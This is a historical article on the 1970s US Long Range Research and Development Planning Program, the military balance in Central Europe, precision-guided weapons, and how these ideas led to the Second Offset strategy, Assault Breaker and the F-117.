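# The Long Range Research and Development Planning Program and the origins of the Second Offset

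## The defense of Western Europe in the early 1970s

The Long Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP) was a study of future weapons that ran from 1973 to 1975. Two agencies of the US Department of Defense funded it. Its panels looked for ways new technology could give a president more choices in responding to a limited Soviet attack. Their best-known conclusion was that conventional weapons accurate enough to land almost on the target could do jobs that planners then assigned to nuclear weapons. Later in the decade, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, turned related ideas into a defense strategy. Since 2014, people have also cited the program as an example in debates about how to organize investment in artificial intelligence.

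The problem behind the study was how to defend West Germany. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which included the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, faced the Warsaw Pact, an alliance of the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies. The border between the alliances ran between West and East Germany, and both sides expected a war to be decided in Central Europe. The Pact had somewhat more soldiers there and far more tanks and artillery. For two decades NATO had compensated by threatening to use nuclear weapons, but by the early 1970s its planners had reason to doubt that this threat would still deter an attack.

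### How many tanks?

Histories of the period often give the Pact an advantage of three to one. Officials at the time got anything from near equality to three to one, depending on what they counted. Smith (1970), in *Washington Post Story on NATO/Pact Tank Balance*, laid out the arithmetic for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, on whose staff Smith worked:

| Tanks in Central Europe, 1970 | Pact | NATO | Ratio |
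|---|---|---|---|
| In active units, on the day mobilization begins | 13,102 | 7,148 | 1.8 to 1 |
| The same, plus NATO's reserve stocks | 13,102 | 11,302 | 1.2 to 1 |
| In active units after 15 days, with Soviet reinforcements | 19,364 | 7,148 | 2.7 to 1 |
| The same, plus NATO's reserve stocks | 19,364 | 11,302 | 1.7 to 1 |

Most of the difference comes from reserve stocks. The Pact kept all its tanks in fighting units, while NATO kept more than a third of its own in storage to replace losses. A *Washington Post* story, which Smith attached, reported that senior Pentagon officials had only just learned of about 5,000 of these stored tanks. Until then they had credited NATO with about 6,000 tanks ready for use. The Pact could field 19,000 after a few weeks, which gives a ratio of just over three to one. Counting every stored tank, however, overstates NATO's strength, because those tanks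 had no crews standing by.

Smith himself judged that the Pact's real advantage in tanks was probably never much above two to one, and later counts agree. The CIA's *Soviet Conventional Forces and the Military Balance in Europe* (1976) listed 18,400 tanks for the Pact and 9,000 for NATO, and 5,600 artillery pieces to NATO's 2,600. The Pact also had 58 divisions to NATO's 25, though most of NATO's were larger. When the CIA (1977) weighted divisions by the quality and quantity of their equipment, the ratio fell from 2.24 to about 1.9, with little difference between American and Soviet scores.

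A defender outnumbered two to one could seemingly survive. Smith cited studies of tank battles in the Second World War, which suggested that defenders could destroy about three tanks for each one they lost. NATO also had more than twice as many anti-tank missile systems as the Pact. The worry was time, because Soviet doctrine called for a fast offensive that would knock out the West German army before it could call up its reserves, and American reinforcements would not arrive until more than two weeks after mobilization began.

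### Why the nuclear threat lost force

Under NATO's strategy of the 1950s, a Soviet invasion would trigger a nuclear response almost at once. In the 1960s the alliance adopted a doctrine called flexible response, which let it choose the level of its response, conventional or nuclear, instead of going straight to all-out nuclear war. According to a CIA summary, NATO would delay using nuclear weapons until its conventional defense failed. But that defense might fail within days, so NATO could still have to use nuclear weapons early in a war. These were mostly "theater" weapons, meaning bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells intended for the battlefield and the area behind it.

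The Soviet Union had reason to doubt that NATO would use nuclear weapons to defend West Germany. If Soviet armies broke through there and NATO fired a few nuclear weapons to stop them, Soviet commanders could reply in kind against NATO's forces. According to the CIA, Soviet leaders thought rapid escalation likely after even a strictly limited NATO strike, and the last step in that escalation was a nuclear exchange between the American and Soviet homelands. In the 1950s the United States was far ahead in the weapons needed for such an exchange, so a president could threaten one with less fear of retaliation. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had enough intercontinental weapons to inflict comparable destruction on the United States. A president who used nuclear weapons first in Germany would now be risking American cities to defend West German territory, and a Soviet leader might reasonably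 bet that no president would do it.

Nuclear parity did not require equal stockpiles. The Soviet Union passed the United States in total warheads only in 1978, according to figures from Grant (2016), a defense analyst writing in *Air Force Magazine*. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003), a history commissioned by the Pentagon's research agency, treats rough parity in intercontinental forces as the change that undercut NATO's plans.

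Soviet forces had begun to hold exercises that no longer ended in a nuclear exchange, which suggested that they were preparing to fight and win with conventional weapons alone. *The Cold War Offset Strategy* (Tomes, 2014) describes planners' resulting fear that a surprise attack might break through before NATO's governments had agreed to use nuclear weapons.

The threat of nuclear escalation had become less believable, but this does not mean that deterrence had collapsed. In 1976 the CIA still thought that the risk of escalation was the main restraint on the Soviet Union, and it pointed out that France and Britain could destroy tens of major Soviet cities by themselves. Still, flexible response could give NATO's leaders the choice it promised only if their conventional forces could hold long enough for them to make it.

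NATO's members could have afforded more troops and tanks, since their combined economies were nearly three times the size of the Pact's and their population was about 50 percent larger. But Van Atta and colleagues report that officials considered matching the Pact's numbers neither practical nor politically feasible. By the mid-1970s, the annual US defense budget had fallen by nearly $100 billion, in 2015 dollars, from its Vietnam War peak. The draft ended in 1973, so the army now had to attract and pay volunteers.

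### Guided weapons in Vietnam and the Middle East

Precision-guided weapons, which correct their course in flight to hit a chosen point or object, had been one success in Vietnam. The Air Force used thousands of them in the last year of the American air war.

The most successful type was the laser-guided bomb. It was an ordinary bomb with a bolt-on kit that added a seeker to the nose and movable fins. The crew of one aircraft shone a laser at the target, and a second aircraft dropped the bomb into the cone of reflected light. The seeker detected the reflection, and the fins steered the bomb toward it in a slight zigzag. With early versions, the first aircraft had to circle the target and hold the beam steady for the roughly 30 seconds the bomb took to fall.

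The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an average of 420 feet for American bombing at the start of the war. In combat tests in 1968, 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs averaged 20 feet, and one in four hit the target directly. The guidance kits cost about $3,000 each.

The gain is larger than it looks because the number of bombs needed depends on the square of the error. If misses scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, an even chance of landing at least one bomb within a distance r takes about (CEP/r)² bombs. For a distance of 20 feet, this is 441 bombs at the old accuracy and one at the new. Real targets are more complicated. An Air Force study estimated that laser-guided bombs were 100 to 200 times as effective as unguided ones against very hard targets,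 and 20 to 40 times as effective against soft or spread-out ones.

The best-documented comparison comes from the Thanh Hoa bridge, a rail and road crossing about 70 miles south of Hanoi. The bridge was 540 feet long and 56 feet wide and rested on a massive concrete pillar. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 7* describes the first big raid, on April 3, 1965. Few of the 79 aircraft scored a hit, and the small radio-guided missiles that struck the bridge bounced off. The next day 46 fighter-bombers dropped some 300 bombs, with no better result. By 1972 the Air Force and Navy had flown 871 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft, and it still stood. On May 13, 1972, F-4 fighters hit it with 26 laser-guided bombs, which knocked the western span off its abutment and closed the bridge to trains for months.

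Accuracy explains only part of the difference between the 1965 and May 1972 results. Several of the bombs dropped in May 1972 weighed 3,000 pounds, while those dropped in 1965 weighed 750. Laser guidance also depended on the weather. Two weeks earlier, cloud had blocked the lasers, and the crews had instead used television-guided bombs, which damaged the roadway but dropped no spans. The wider record is stronger evidence of the bombs' accuracy. Of more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs that the Air Force dropped between February 1972 and February 1973, about 5,100 were direct hits.

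Defending Germany meant destroying tanks, which, unlike bridges, can move. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that laser-guided bombs were used in about 10 percent of attacks on enemy tanks in Vietnam and accounted for 22 percent of the tanks destroyed. These figures are encouraging, but the crews could see the tanks and attacked in daylight and fair weather, both of which are less common in Central Europe for much of the year.

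The second body of evidence came from the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with mostly Soviet weapons. In the Sinai, Egyptian infantry used missiles that gunners steered by wire to destroy Israeli tanks that counterattacked without enough infantry and artillery support. Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles and guns shot down Israel's American-built jets. The war cannot have prompted the planning program, because the minutes of its technology panel's first meeting are dated August 31, 1973, more than a month before the fighting began. But the panels did most of their work after the war, when its results were available to them.

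The results offered NATO some encouragement, since infantry had stopped armor and NATO was short of tanks. The air battle was more worrying, because NATO was counting on better aircraft and pilots to break up a Pact advance. Similar air defenses had already made operations difficult for American crews over North Vietnam, and Van Atta and colleagues argue that the two wars cast doubt on whether NATO's superiority in the air could make up for its weakness on the ground. The wars also exposed the limits of the laser-guided bomb, which worked very well, but only if a crew could fly close enough to see the target and survive there until the bomb hit. Circling with the early laser equipment was already too dangerous around Hanoi.

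### Offset strategies and the Pentagon's research offices

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers, by competing in something else, usually technology. The standard earlier example is President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s. He did not want to pay for an army the size of the Soviet one, so the United States built a much larger nuclear force than the Soviet Union's instead. That advantage eroded as the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, and NATO needed a new way to offset Soviet numbers.

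Writers now call Eisenhower's policy the First Offset and the effort of the 1970s and 1980s the Second Offset, but nobody numbered them at the time. The numbers became common after 2014, when Pentagon officials began to talk about a third. In November 2014 Tomes was still writing of "the Cold War offset strategy", but by 2016 Grant was using "Second Offset" as an established name.

The director of defense research and engineering was largely responsible for the search for a new advantage. A 1958 law had created the post to supervise all of the Pentagon's research. John S. Foster Jr. held it for about eight years from the mid-1960s. He and the earlier directors had backgrounds in nuclear weapons, while Malcolm Currie, who took over during the planning program, had run an electronics laboratory at Hughes Aircraft.

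DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, was also created in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, alarmed Washington. It was called ARPA until 1972, and the program's papers still use that name. DARPA has no laboratories, so its managers pick risky projects and pay companies and universities to carry them out. In the late 1960s its director still formally reported to the secretary of defense, but Foster had taken control of the agency because he worried that it was becoming a science foundation with little to offer the armed services. Its budget fell by almost half within two years as projects moved elsewhere. Stephen Lukasik, its director when the planning program began, was looking for new directions for what remained of the agency, and paid for several studies of what the military would need.

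The Defense Nuclear Agency (DNA) worked on the effects of nuclear weapons and the planning for their use, so it was a less obvious partner for a study that became famous for conventional weapons. But unlike DARPA, it had, through that work, a staff of officers and analysts who had spent years helping military commands work out how a war would be fought and what they would have to hit. In 1973 the two agencies agreed to fund the planning program together.

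## What the planning program studied and recommended, 1973–75

Fred Wikner proposed the planning program just after returning from Vietnam, where he was science adviser to General Creighton Abrams, the American commander. He wanted DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency to study what research the military would need after what looked like major and lasting changes in warfare. Stephen Lukasik, DARPA's director at the time, recounts this in an essay in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by the strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter. According to Lukasik, the organizers chose the program's name partly because its acronym, LRRDPP, was unpronounceable and forgettable, and they wanted to avoid attention until they had results.

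Lukasik had his own reasons to be interested. In *Unpublished Autobiographical Essay of Steve Lukasik on His Accomplishments at ARPA*, Lukasik (2019) recalled that most of the agency's programs concerned strategic nuclear weapons and had little connection to the wars the United States was fighting or was likely to fight. He merged three small offices for counterinsurgency, sensors and engineering into a Tactical Technology Office for land, sea and air warfare. He also doubted that the armed services' lists of requirements reflected what they needed. In an interview, Lukasik (2007) described going to meetings of American and European political scientists to hear about the underlying problems for himself. The planning program similarly started from wars that might happen and worked toward the equipment needed to fight them.

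### Who took part

The program had three panels. Albert Wohlstetter chaired the one on strategic alternatives, Don Hicks the one on advanced technology, and Jack Rosengren the one on munitions. Four industrial contractors supplied expertise on subjects including naval warfare, reconnaissance, and nuclear munitions, and senior officials from the Pentagon and the armed services joined the sessions. D. A. Paolucci of Lulejian & Associates, a Virginia firm, prepared a draft summary report dated February 7, 1975, by which time Lukasik had left DARPA. The Defense Nuclear Agency declassified the draft in 1978.

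Wohlstetter was the best known of the three chairmen. He had trained in logic and made his name in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, by studying whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack on their bases. By 1973 he was publicly questioning whether deterrence had to rest on threats to kill civilians, so a study of more selective weapons suited him. Lukasik writes that the study gave his views a technical foundation.

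Lukasik credits Wohlstetter with changing how the other participants thought. He recalls that weapon developers concentrated on killing targets and gave no thought to sparing everything else. They imagined a war in just enough detail to justify the device they already wanted to build. Planners focused mostly on executing the American plan for all-out nuclear war and on a Soviet thrust through the Fulda Gap, a corridor of low ground leading into West Germany. Wohlstetter pressed the panels to consider needs that nobody had yet recognized. Lukasik admired Wohlstetter and was introducing a selection of his papers, so he may overstate Wohlstetter's influence.

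### From scenarios to weapons

The defense analyst FitzGerald (2014), in *Technology strategy then and now*, quotes the program's papers on its purpose, which was to assess how the Pentagon's research should shift to support flexible response. The participants took nuclear parity as given, which left the question of how to deter smaller Soviet moves. According to Lukasik, they considered five kinds:

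- Soviet participation in a war between other countries
- an attack on a country on the edge of the Soviet Union
- an attack on a single member of NATO
- an attack on NATO as a whole
- threats against selected targets in the United States

Lukasik writes that existing plans had neglected attacks on neighboring countries and on single NATO members. The panels then worked through particular wars in detail. FitzGerald counts seven scenarios, and Lukasik describes four. In one, a Soviet military exercise turned into an attack on Norway. In another, an exercise was the start of an air and sea invasion of Hokkaido, Japan's northern island. The other two were a Soviet and Iraqi attack on Iran, and a ground and air attack on Yugoslavia by forces from Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. In all four, the attacker aimed to advance quickly, before the defenders could mobilize.

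These four wars all take place outside West Germany. The balance in Central Europe was the main reason flexible response was in trouble, and an attack on NATO as a whole was one of the five cases. But the participants also wanted ways to respond in places where the United States had few forces nearby and where a nuclear threat would have been even harder to believe. They looked at real crises too, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the American bombing of Hanoi in December 1972.

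For each scenario, the analysts drew up sets of military and industrial targets and looked for those where the smallest force would do the attacker the most damage in a short but decisive time. They then applied what Lukasik calls "dual criteria," which required a weapon to destroy its target and leave everything else undamaged. The team used the scenarios to develop four types of response, labeled alpha to delta, and worked out which weapons and technologies these would require.

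The requirement to spare everything else had a strategic purpose as well as a humanitarian one. Lukasik argued in his autobiographical essay that any move in a fight between two nuclear powers could lead to escalation, so each side has to pursue its aims at the lowest possible level of violence. A president might well do nothing if the only way to stop a Soviet column in northern Norway was to devastate Norwegian towns, and Soviet leaders could expect as much. A president who could destroy the column's bridges and fuel depots without devastating the towns could more credibly promise to act.

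### Why accuracy could replace explosive power

The program's best-known conclusion was that very accurate conventional weapons could deter an attack as effectively as battlefield nuclear weapons. Planners had in mind the kind of target, such as a bridge or bunker, that had resisted hundreds of unguided bombs in Vietnam. Participants called the accuracy they wanted "near zero miss".

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a weapon destroys its target if it lands within a distance R, its lethal radius. If misses scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one shot succeeds is

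1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where CEP is the circular error probable. When R equals the CEP, half the shots land close enough, so the formula gives one half. The table applies it to a weapon with a lethal radius of 10 meters, a figure chosen for illustration.

| CEP | Chance that one shot destroys the target | Shots needed for at least a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 0.7% | 333 |
| 30 meters | 7.4% | 30 |
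| 10 meters | 50% | 4 |
| 5 meters | 94% | 1 |

Reducing a weapon's circular error probable (CEP) from 100 meters to 10 meters would let a commander destroy a bridge with a few missiles, fired within hours of an attack, instead of a major air campaign.

The alternative is to leave the accuracy at 100 meters and use a bigger explosion. To match the 10-meter weapon's 50 percent chance, the lethal radius has to grow from 10 meters to 100. Blast radius grows only with the cube root of the explosion's energy, so a tenfold increase in radius takes a thousand times as much explosive. If the original weapon carried half a ton, its replacement would need 500 tons. No aircraft or missile could deliver that much except as a nuclear weapon with a yield of half a kiloton.

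Wohlstetter had made this argument in a 1967 address, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint. He calculated that, against a small target, a tenfold improvement in accuracy was as effective as a 1,000-fold increase in yield. He noted that the Hiroshima bomb had only 1,000 to 2,000 times the yield of the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War. A tenfold gain in accuracy could therefore increase a conventional weapon's effectiveness against a single small target about as much as the invention of the atomic bomb had.

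The two routes differ greatly in how much they destroy besides the target. A weapon with a lethal radius of 100 meters affects a hundred times the area of one with a 10-meter radius, and nearly all of the extra area lies outside the target. The larger weapon would also spread radiation and break the taboo on using nuclear weapons, the step a president would be most reluctant to take.

### The nuclear options

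The participants considered both precision conventional weapons and nuclear munitions with yields below one kiloton for the defender, and did not set out to eliminate nuclear weapons. Greater accuracy made both types more useful. Lukasik recalls that planners had long relied on high yields to make up for inaccurate delivery and for uncertainty about a target's location and how much it could withstand. With less uncertainty, they could use a much smaller nuclear weapon.

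Some targets were also too strong for conventional explosives. John Foster, the Pentagon's former research director, once told Lukasik in a conversation about underground missile silos that "10 kilotons on the roof does it every time." With an exact hit, a far smaller warhead could be enough, but it would still be nuclear. Lukasik's summary of the technologies also includes low-yield weapons that burrow into the ground before exploding. An underground explosion transmits more of its energy to buried structures, so it needs less yield to destroy them.

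The nuclear half of the program's work is easy to forget because the program is now famous for its conventional weapons. But small nuclear weapons fitted the aim of giving a president more choices, and one of the two sponsors existed to study nuclear effects. Writing in the 1980s, Wohlstetter thought that accuracy would make it easier to keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear, but he did not expect it to make nuclear weapons unnecessary.

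### Moving targets

The argument for accuracy is strongest for fixed targets, because a small CEP helps only if the target is still at the aim point when the weapon arrives. Planners can look up the coordinates of bridges, runways, depots and headquarters before the war.

Tanks often move before a missile can reach them. A tank moving at 20 kilometers an hour covers more than 3 kilometers in ten minutes. If it takes that long to spot the tank, pass on its position, and launch and fly a missile, the missile can land exactly where it was aimed and still miss by 3 kilometers. To hit the tank, the missile needs either updated information in flight or a sensor that can find the tank. The number of tanks is a further difficulty. Destroying a dozen bridges might take fifty missiles at a CEP of 10 meters, but the Warsaw Pact had more than 13,000 tanks in Central Europe.

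Accurate attacks on fixed points could still slow an armored advance by cutting its roads and fuel supply. Destroying the tanks themselves was a separate problem, which DARPA took up later in the decade with a demonstration called Assault Breaker.

### The ten technologies

FitzGerald lists ten technologies that the program identified. The participants expected their value to come from combining them.

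| Technology | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sensors for weapons guidance | Let a weapon detect its target, ideally at night and in bad weather |
| Correlation guidance | Finds a missile's position by matching what it sees with a stored picture or map |
| Data links | Carry information by radio between weapons, aircraft and commanders |
| Data compression | Shrinks images and other data so that a limited radio channel can carry them |
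| Sea and land mines | Block an advance; the aim was to lay them quickly |
| Artillery rockets and launchers | Deliver warheads from the ground, without risking aircraft |
| High-mobility vehicles | Move forces quickly over rough ground |
| Packet communication | Splits messages into small blocks that can take different routes through a network |
| Large-scale integration | Puts thousands of transistors on one chip, making computers small enough for a missile |
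| Cruise missiles and remotely piloted vehicles | Fly to the target, or watch it, without a crew |

Correlation guidance was central to hitting fixed targets from far away. A long-range missile of the time steered mainly by inertial guidance, which measured the missile's accelerations and calculated its position from them. Small measurement errors add up, so the calculated position becomes less accurate the longer the missile flies. Correlation guidance corrects this error by comparing the ground with a stored image. Before launch, technicians load a picture or map of an area along the route into the missile's computer. When the missile reaches that area, it scans the ground with an optical, microwave or radar sensor, and the computer shifts the new image across the stored one until the two match. The size of the shift shows how far off course the missile is. A last match close to the target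 can remove most of the accumulated error, however long the flight. Unlike laser guidance, this does not require an aircraft to stay nearby and point a beam at the target.

Several other items on the list support this one. Matching two images takes a lot of computation, so the panel cared about large-scale integration. An operator steering a weapon from a distance needs pictures from it, which requires a data link and some compression.

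Satellite navigation later gave weapons another way to find their position. FitzGerald credits the program with identifying the Global Positioning System (GPS) as one of the technologies behind the Second Offset, but his list of ten technologies includes neither GPS nor stealth, the design of aircraft to be hard to detect by radar. Lukasik's summary of the program's technologies also omits both. He names stealth among DARPA's achievements of the period but does not connect it to the program. The lists do not support treating either technology as one of the program's recommendations.

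Some of the ten technologies came from existing work rather than from the scenarios. DARPA had already built the ARPANET, the packet network from which the internet grew. It had also flown remotely piloted helicopters during the Vietnam War, though Lukasik recalls that most of the flights ended in a crash. Two studies of remotely piloted vehicles by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also contributed significantly to the program. The participants knew what was in the laboratories before they began. The scenarios helped them decide which of these projects mattered and how they might work together, which the Pentagon's usual planning had not done.

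### The cost and the American lead

The program's funding requests totaled roughly $2.7 billion. FitzGerald compares this with the Pentagon's 1975 research and development budget of $8.6 billion. The total is 31 percent of that budget (he gives 27 percent), but the comparison makes the program look more expensive than it was, because the requests covered different periods and the budget covered a single year. Spread evenly over five years, for example, $2.7 billion would have taken about 6 percent of a budget that size each year. The requests were also preliminary and apparently incomplete, so the total is at best a rough indication of scale.

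An obvious objection was that the Soviet Union would build accurate weapons too. NATO depended on a limited number of ports, airfields and depots to bring in reinforcements, and accurate weapons could destroy these fixed targets. The Advanced Technology Panel answered in the introduction to its report that its "fundamental premise" was that American competitiveness and creativity would keep the country's weapons ahead of Soviet ones of the same date, as long as the Pentagon and Congress provided adequate support.

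The panel thus conceded that the Soviet Union might copy any particular weapon, but it was betting that the United States would have a better one by then. The bet was reasonable because many of the proposed weapons depended on computing, in which the United States had a clear advantage. In FitzGerald's view, the premise remained sound for many years. It was still an assumption about the future, and not everyone at the Pentagon was so confident. In October 1975, an article in the department's *Commanders Digest* (1975) described the United States as technologically superior to the rest of the world but identified "causes for concern" ahead.

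The panel observed that pocket calculators already showed the advantages of large-scale integration, while much of the military's newest equipment still used chips from earlier generations, which held far fewer components. It blamed the way the government and its contractors managed procurement, and found no basic fault in the chips.

Delay was especially harmful in this field. In his 1967 address, Wohlstetter had estimated that the speed of computer processors and memory was increasing tenfold every four years. At that rate, a missile that entered service eight years after its designers had chosen its computer would carry one a hundred times slower than the best available. The American lead over the Soviet Union in electronics belonged largely to commercial companies, and the armed forces could benefit from it only as fast as they could buy the new technology.

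## How the ideas became a strategy and weapons, 1974–91

The planning program produced reports, and neither of its sponsors could order the armed services to buy anything. Other officials, who had plans of their own, turned ideas like these into weapons.

### Redirecting DARPA

Malcolm Currie became the Pentagon's research director in 1973, according to Tomes, or 1974, according to Van Atta and colleagues. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted him to use new technology to answer the Soviet military buildup. Currie picked George Heilmeier, who also came from the electronics industry, to succeed Lukasik as head of DARPA. They wanted the agency to combine basic research with a few projects big enough to matter.

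Heilmeier grouped most of DARPA's work under a small number of goals. He asked his managers a fixed set of questions about each project, such as what was new in it, what difference success would make, and what test would prove the idea. Large demonstrations were expensive and might fail, so he gave them a separate budget category so that the rest of the agency's research would keep its money if Congress cut one. He and Currie also pushed managers to get a commitment, and sometimes part of the funding, from one of the armed services.

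Much of what William Perry later championed was under way before he arrived at the Pentagon. Tomes reports that Currie planned to spend about 40 percent of the Pentagon's research money for fiscal year 1977, more than $4 billion, on battlefield problems. Currie's last statement to Congress, *The Department of Defense Program of Research, Development, Test and Evaluation* (Currie 1977), has sections on countering a Warsaw Pact attack and on small missiles that guide themselves to their targets.

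### A plan for breaking up an attack

The Defense Nuclear Agency paid for a follow-on to the planning program, led by the analyst Joseph Braddock. His group studied how a Warsaw Pact attack would unfold. Soviet commanders planned to advance in waves, called echelons. The first would hit NATO's front line, and the "follow-on forces" behind it would pour through any gap. According to Tomes, a single NATO battalion might face 120 tanks within half an hour. If NATO could delay or destroy the later waves before they arrived, its front-line units would have a better chance of holding.

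Braddock's group concluded that NATO could disrupt such an attack with a few nuclear weapons per army division, or with conventional weapons if they were accurate enough. The conventional version had five parts:

- an airborne radar that could detect movement up to 300 kilometers inside enemy territory
- a ground radar to find targets within 20 kilometers, for the close battle
- a guided missile, or "bus," that would carry several smaller weapons to the target area
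- submunitions, the smaller weapons themselves, which would each find and attack a target after release
- a system for quickly combining information from the radars, intelligence sources and message traffic

This concept addressed the problem of moving targets, which accurate attacks on fixed coordinates could not solve. Others made similar proposals to DARPA. In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar expert at the agency, suggested steering a missile toward moving vehicles with a radar that detects them. Robert Whalen of the manufacturer Martin Marietta proposed filling a Patriot missile with self-guiding submunitions. Robert Moore, who ran the Tactical Technology Office that Lukasik had created, combined these ideas into one proposal and asked Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center at MIT, to assess it.

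Some people thought the project was wrong for DARPA because it would mostly combine existing or nearly finished technology at great expense. A 1976 Defense Science Board summer study helped overcome this objection. Its members reviewed the available radars, missiles, submunitions and computers and concluded that engineers could make them work together. They pointed out that nobody had tried, and recommended a demonstration.

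### What Brown and Perry added

Harold Brown became defense secretary in 1977 and told Perry, his new research chief, that he wanted help to "deal with the Soviets." Heilmeier briefed Perry on the projects he had started with Currie. Perry, who had a background in electronic surveillance, thought some of these projects could greatly strengthen NATO's forces.

Brown and Perry gave these projects a single purpose, to make up for the Soviet advantage in numbers. Perry (1978), in *The FY 1979 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development, and Acquisition*, told Congress that the United States could not do everything that was technically possible. He wanted to cut programs with marginal returns and concentrate on those that would multiply the effectiveness of existing forces. He ranked precision-guided weapons first. His goals for them were that American forces should be able to see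 every important target on the battlefield at any time, hit any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit.

The three goals depend on one another because stopping a tank column requires finding it, hitting it and penetrating its armor. Perry was therefore asking for sensors, guidance and warheads together, which the services usually bought through separate programs.

He also had more authority than Currie, because Congress had upgraded the post to under secretary and added responsibility for buying weapons as well as developing them. The Defense Nuclear Agency now came under Perry, so both sponsors of the planning program answered to the same official. DARPA's budget also almost doubled between 1977 and 1981.

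The word "offset" was already in use in 1978, when Perry spoke of an "investment strategy" with weapons that would "help offset the numerical superiority" facing NATO. By December 1980 the phrase "offset strategy" was established. Perry's *The Department of Defense Statement on Technology and Military Manpower* (1980) has a section called "Technology as an Offset to Numbers" and refers to "our offset strategy." Brown likewise wrote in *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 1982* (1981) that technology could help offset an adversary's numerical advantages.

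Perry's 1980 statement also sets out the arithmetic behind the strategy. Matching the Soviet Union weapon for weapon would have meant roughly tripling American production and doubling the size of the peacetime army. The Warsaw Pact had more than twice as many tanks as NATO. By a conventional estimate, tanks outnumbered two to one have to be four times as effective to compensate, because the smaller force takes twice as much fire and has half as many tanks to absorb it. Perry proposed to support the existing tanks with surveillance, jam-proof communications, precise navigation and missiles that needed no guidance from a crew after launch, rather than rely on building tanks four times as good.

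Perry gave this statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Impact of Technology on Military Manpower Requirements, Readiness, and Operations* (1980). Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the hearing, supported the basic strategy but worried that the services were buying equipment too complex to maintain. On average, only 56 percent of the Air Force's F-15 fighters and 53 percent of the Navy's F-14s were fit for their missions in fiscal year 1979. Nunn added that the United States too often led in the laboratory while the Soviet Union led in equipment in service.

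Perry replied that good electronics could make weapons simpler to use, just as people can use a pocket calculator without understanding semiconductors. Brown accepted that quality could substitute for quantity only up to a point. He warned against letting the gap in numbers widen further, and planned to buy cheaper, simpler systems alongside the advanced ones.

### Assault Breaker

DARPA's new director, Robert Fossum, approved Moore's project in 1978 under the name Assault Breaker. Fossum worried that a system with so many connected parts might be fragile in battle, but he thought the possible benefit justified a test.

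An attack would work as follows:

1. An aircraft flying well behind NATO's lines scans enemy territory with a radar called Pave Mover. The radar makes images of the ground and also detects vehicles on the move, because their echoes return at a slightly different frequency from those of the ground around them.
2. The aircraft sends its data to a processing center, where operators locate and track a group of tanks.
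3. A launcher on the ground fires a missile toward the place where the tanks should be when it arrives.
4. The radar keeps tracking the tanks and the missile, and the missile receives corrections in flight.
5. Above the target area the missile releases its submunitions. Each one uses its own sensor to find a tank and steers into it.

The radar's corrections in flight only have to bring the missile near the target, because the submunitions' sensors can then find it. Suppose a missile takes two and a half minutes to reach a tank moving at 20 kilometers an hour. The tank will have moved about 830 meters since launch, probably too far for a small submunition to find it. If the missile gets its last correction 15 seconds before the submunitions start to search, the tank will have moved only about 80 meters since then.

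The contractors first improved the separate components, then tested competing versions, and then combined them in increasingly complex trials. Van Atta and colleagues report that in December 1982, at the White Sands range in New Mexico, a missile guided by a Pave Mover radar released five submunitions above five stationary tanks, and all five hit. Tomes dates the successful demonstration to late 1981 and puts the targets ninety miles away.

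The test showed that the parts could work together, which had been the main doubt. It was much weaker evidence of how reliable they would be. A submunition with only a 55 percent hit rate would still hit five out of five targets in about one test in twenty. The tanks were also stationary, whereas the system was meant to hit moving columns.

### What the services bought

The Army and the Air Force never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system. It required the Air Force to find targets for an Army missile within minutes, on a scale the two services had never attempted. It also competed with the Air Force's preference for attacking tanks from aircraft and with the rockets and helicopter weapons the Army was developing. Van Atta and colleagues hold that Assault Breaker threatened the services' existing programs. Tomes writes that it did not, but what happened next fits the first view better.

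In 1983, under pressure from Congress to reduce duplication, the Pentagon created joint programs based on the demonstration. The radar became JSTARS, an Air Force aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground and sends the information to Army commanders as well. Both services were supposed to use the missile, but the Air Force dropped out in favor of cruise missiles. The Army went ahead with the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS). It carried a warhead for use against troops and equipment, not self-guiding anti-tank submunitions, which were only beginning to enter service twenty years after the test.

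NATO did adopt the underlying idea. In November 1984 it approved Follow-on Forces Attack, a plan from its top commander, General Bernard Rogers, that made striking the later waves an official mission. Planners eventually assigned nearly 100 existing and future weapons and sensors to it.

### The F-117

The F-117 stealth aircraft had a different origin and a much smoother path. In 1974 Chuck Myers, who ran air warfare programs in Currie's office, described to Moore an attack aircraft that radar could barely detect. Myers called it Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in a popular play. Shortly afterward, Currie sent a memo complaining about the lack of innovation in Pentagon research and inviting radical ideas, and Moore submitted Myers's idea.

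Designers had already made some secret reconnaissance aircraft harder to detect by radar. An attack aircraft had to be far harder to detect, and would rely mainly on its shape and special coatings. DARPA paid several companies for studies but had not invited Lockheed. Lockheed asked to take part without payment and won the contract to build two small test aircraft, called Have Blue.

The Air Force saw little use for a slow, unmaneuverable aircraft that could fly only at night, and feared losing money for its new F-16 fighter. Currie and General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff, agreed that the Air Force would support the project and that the money would not come out of existing Air Force programs.

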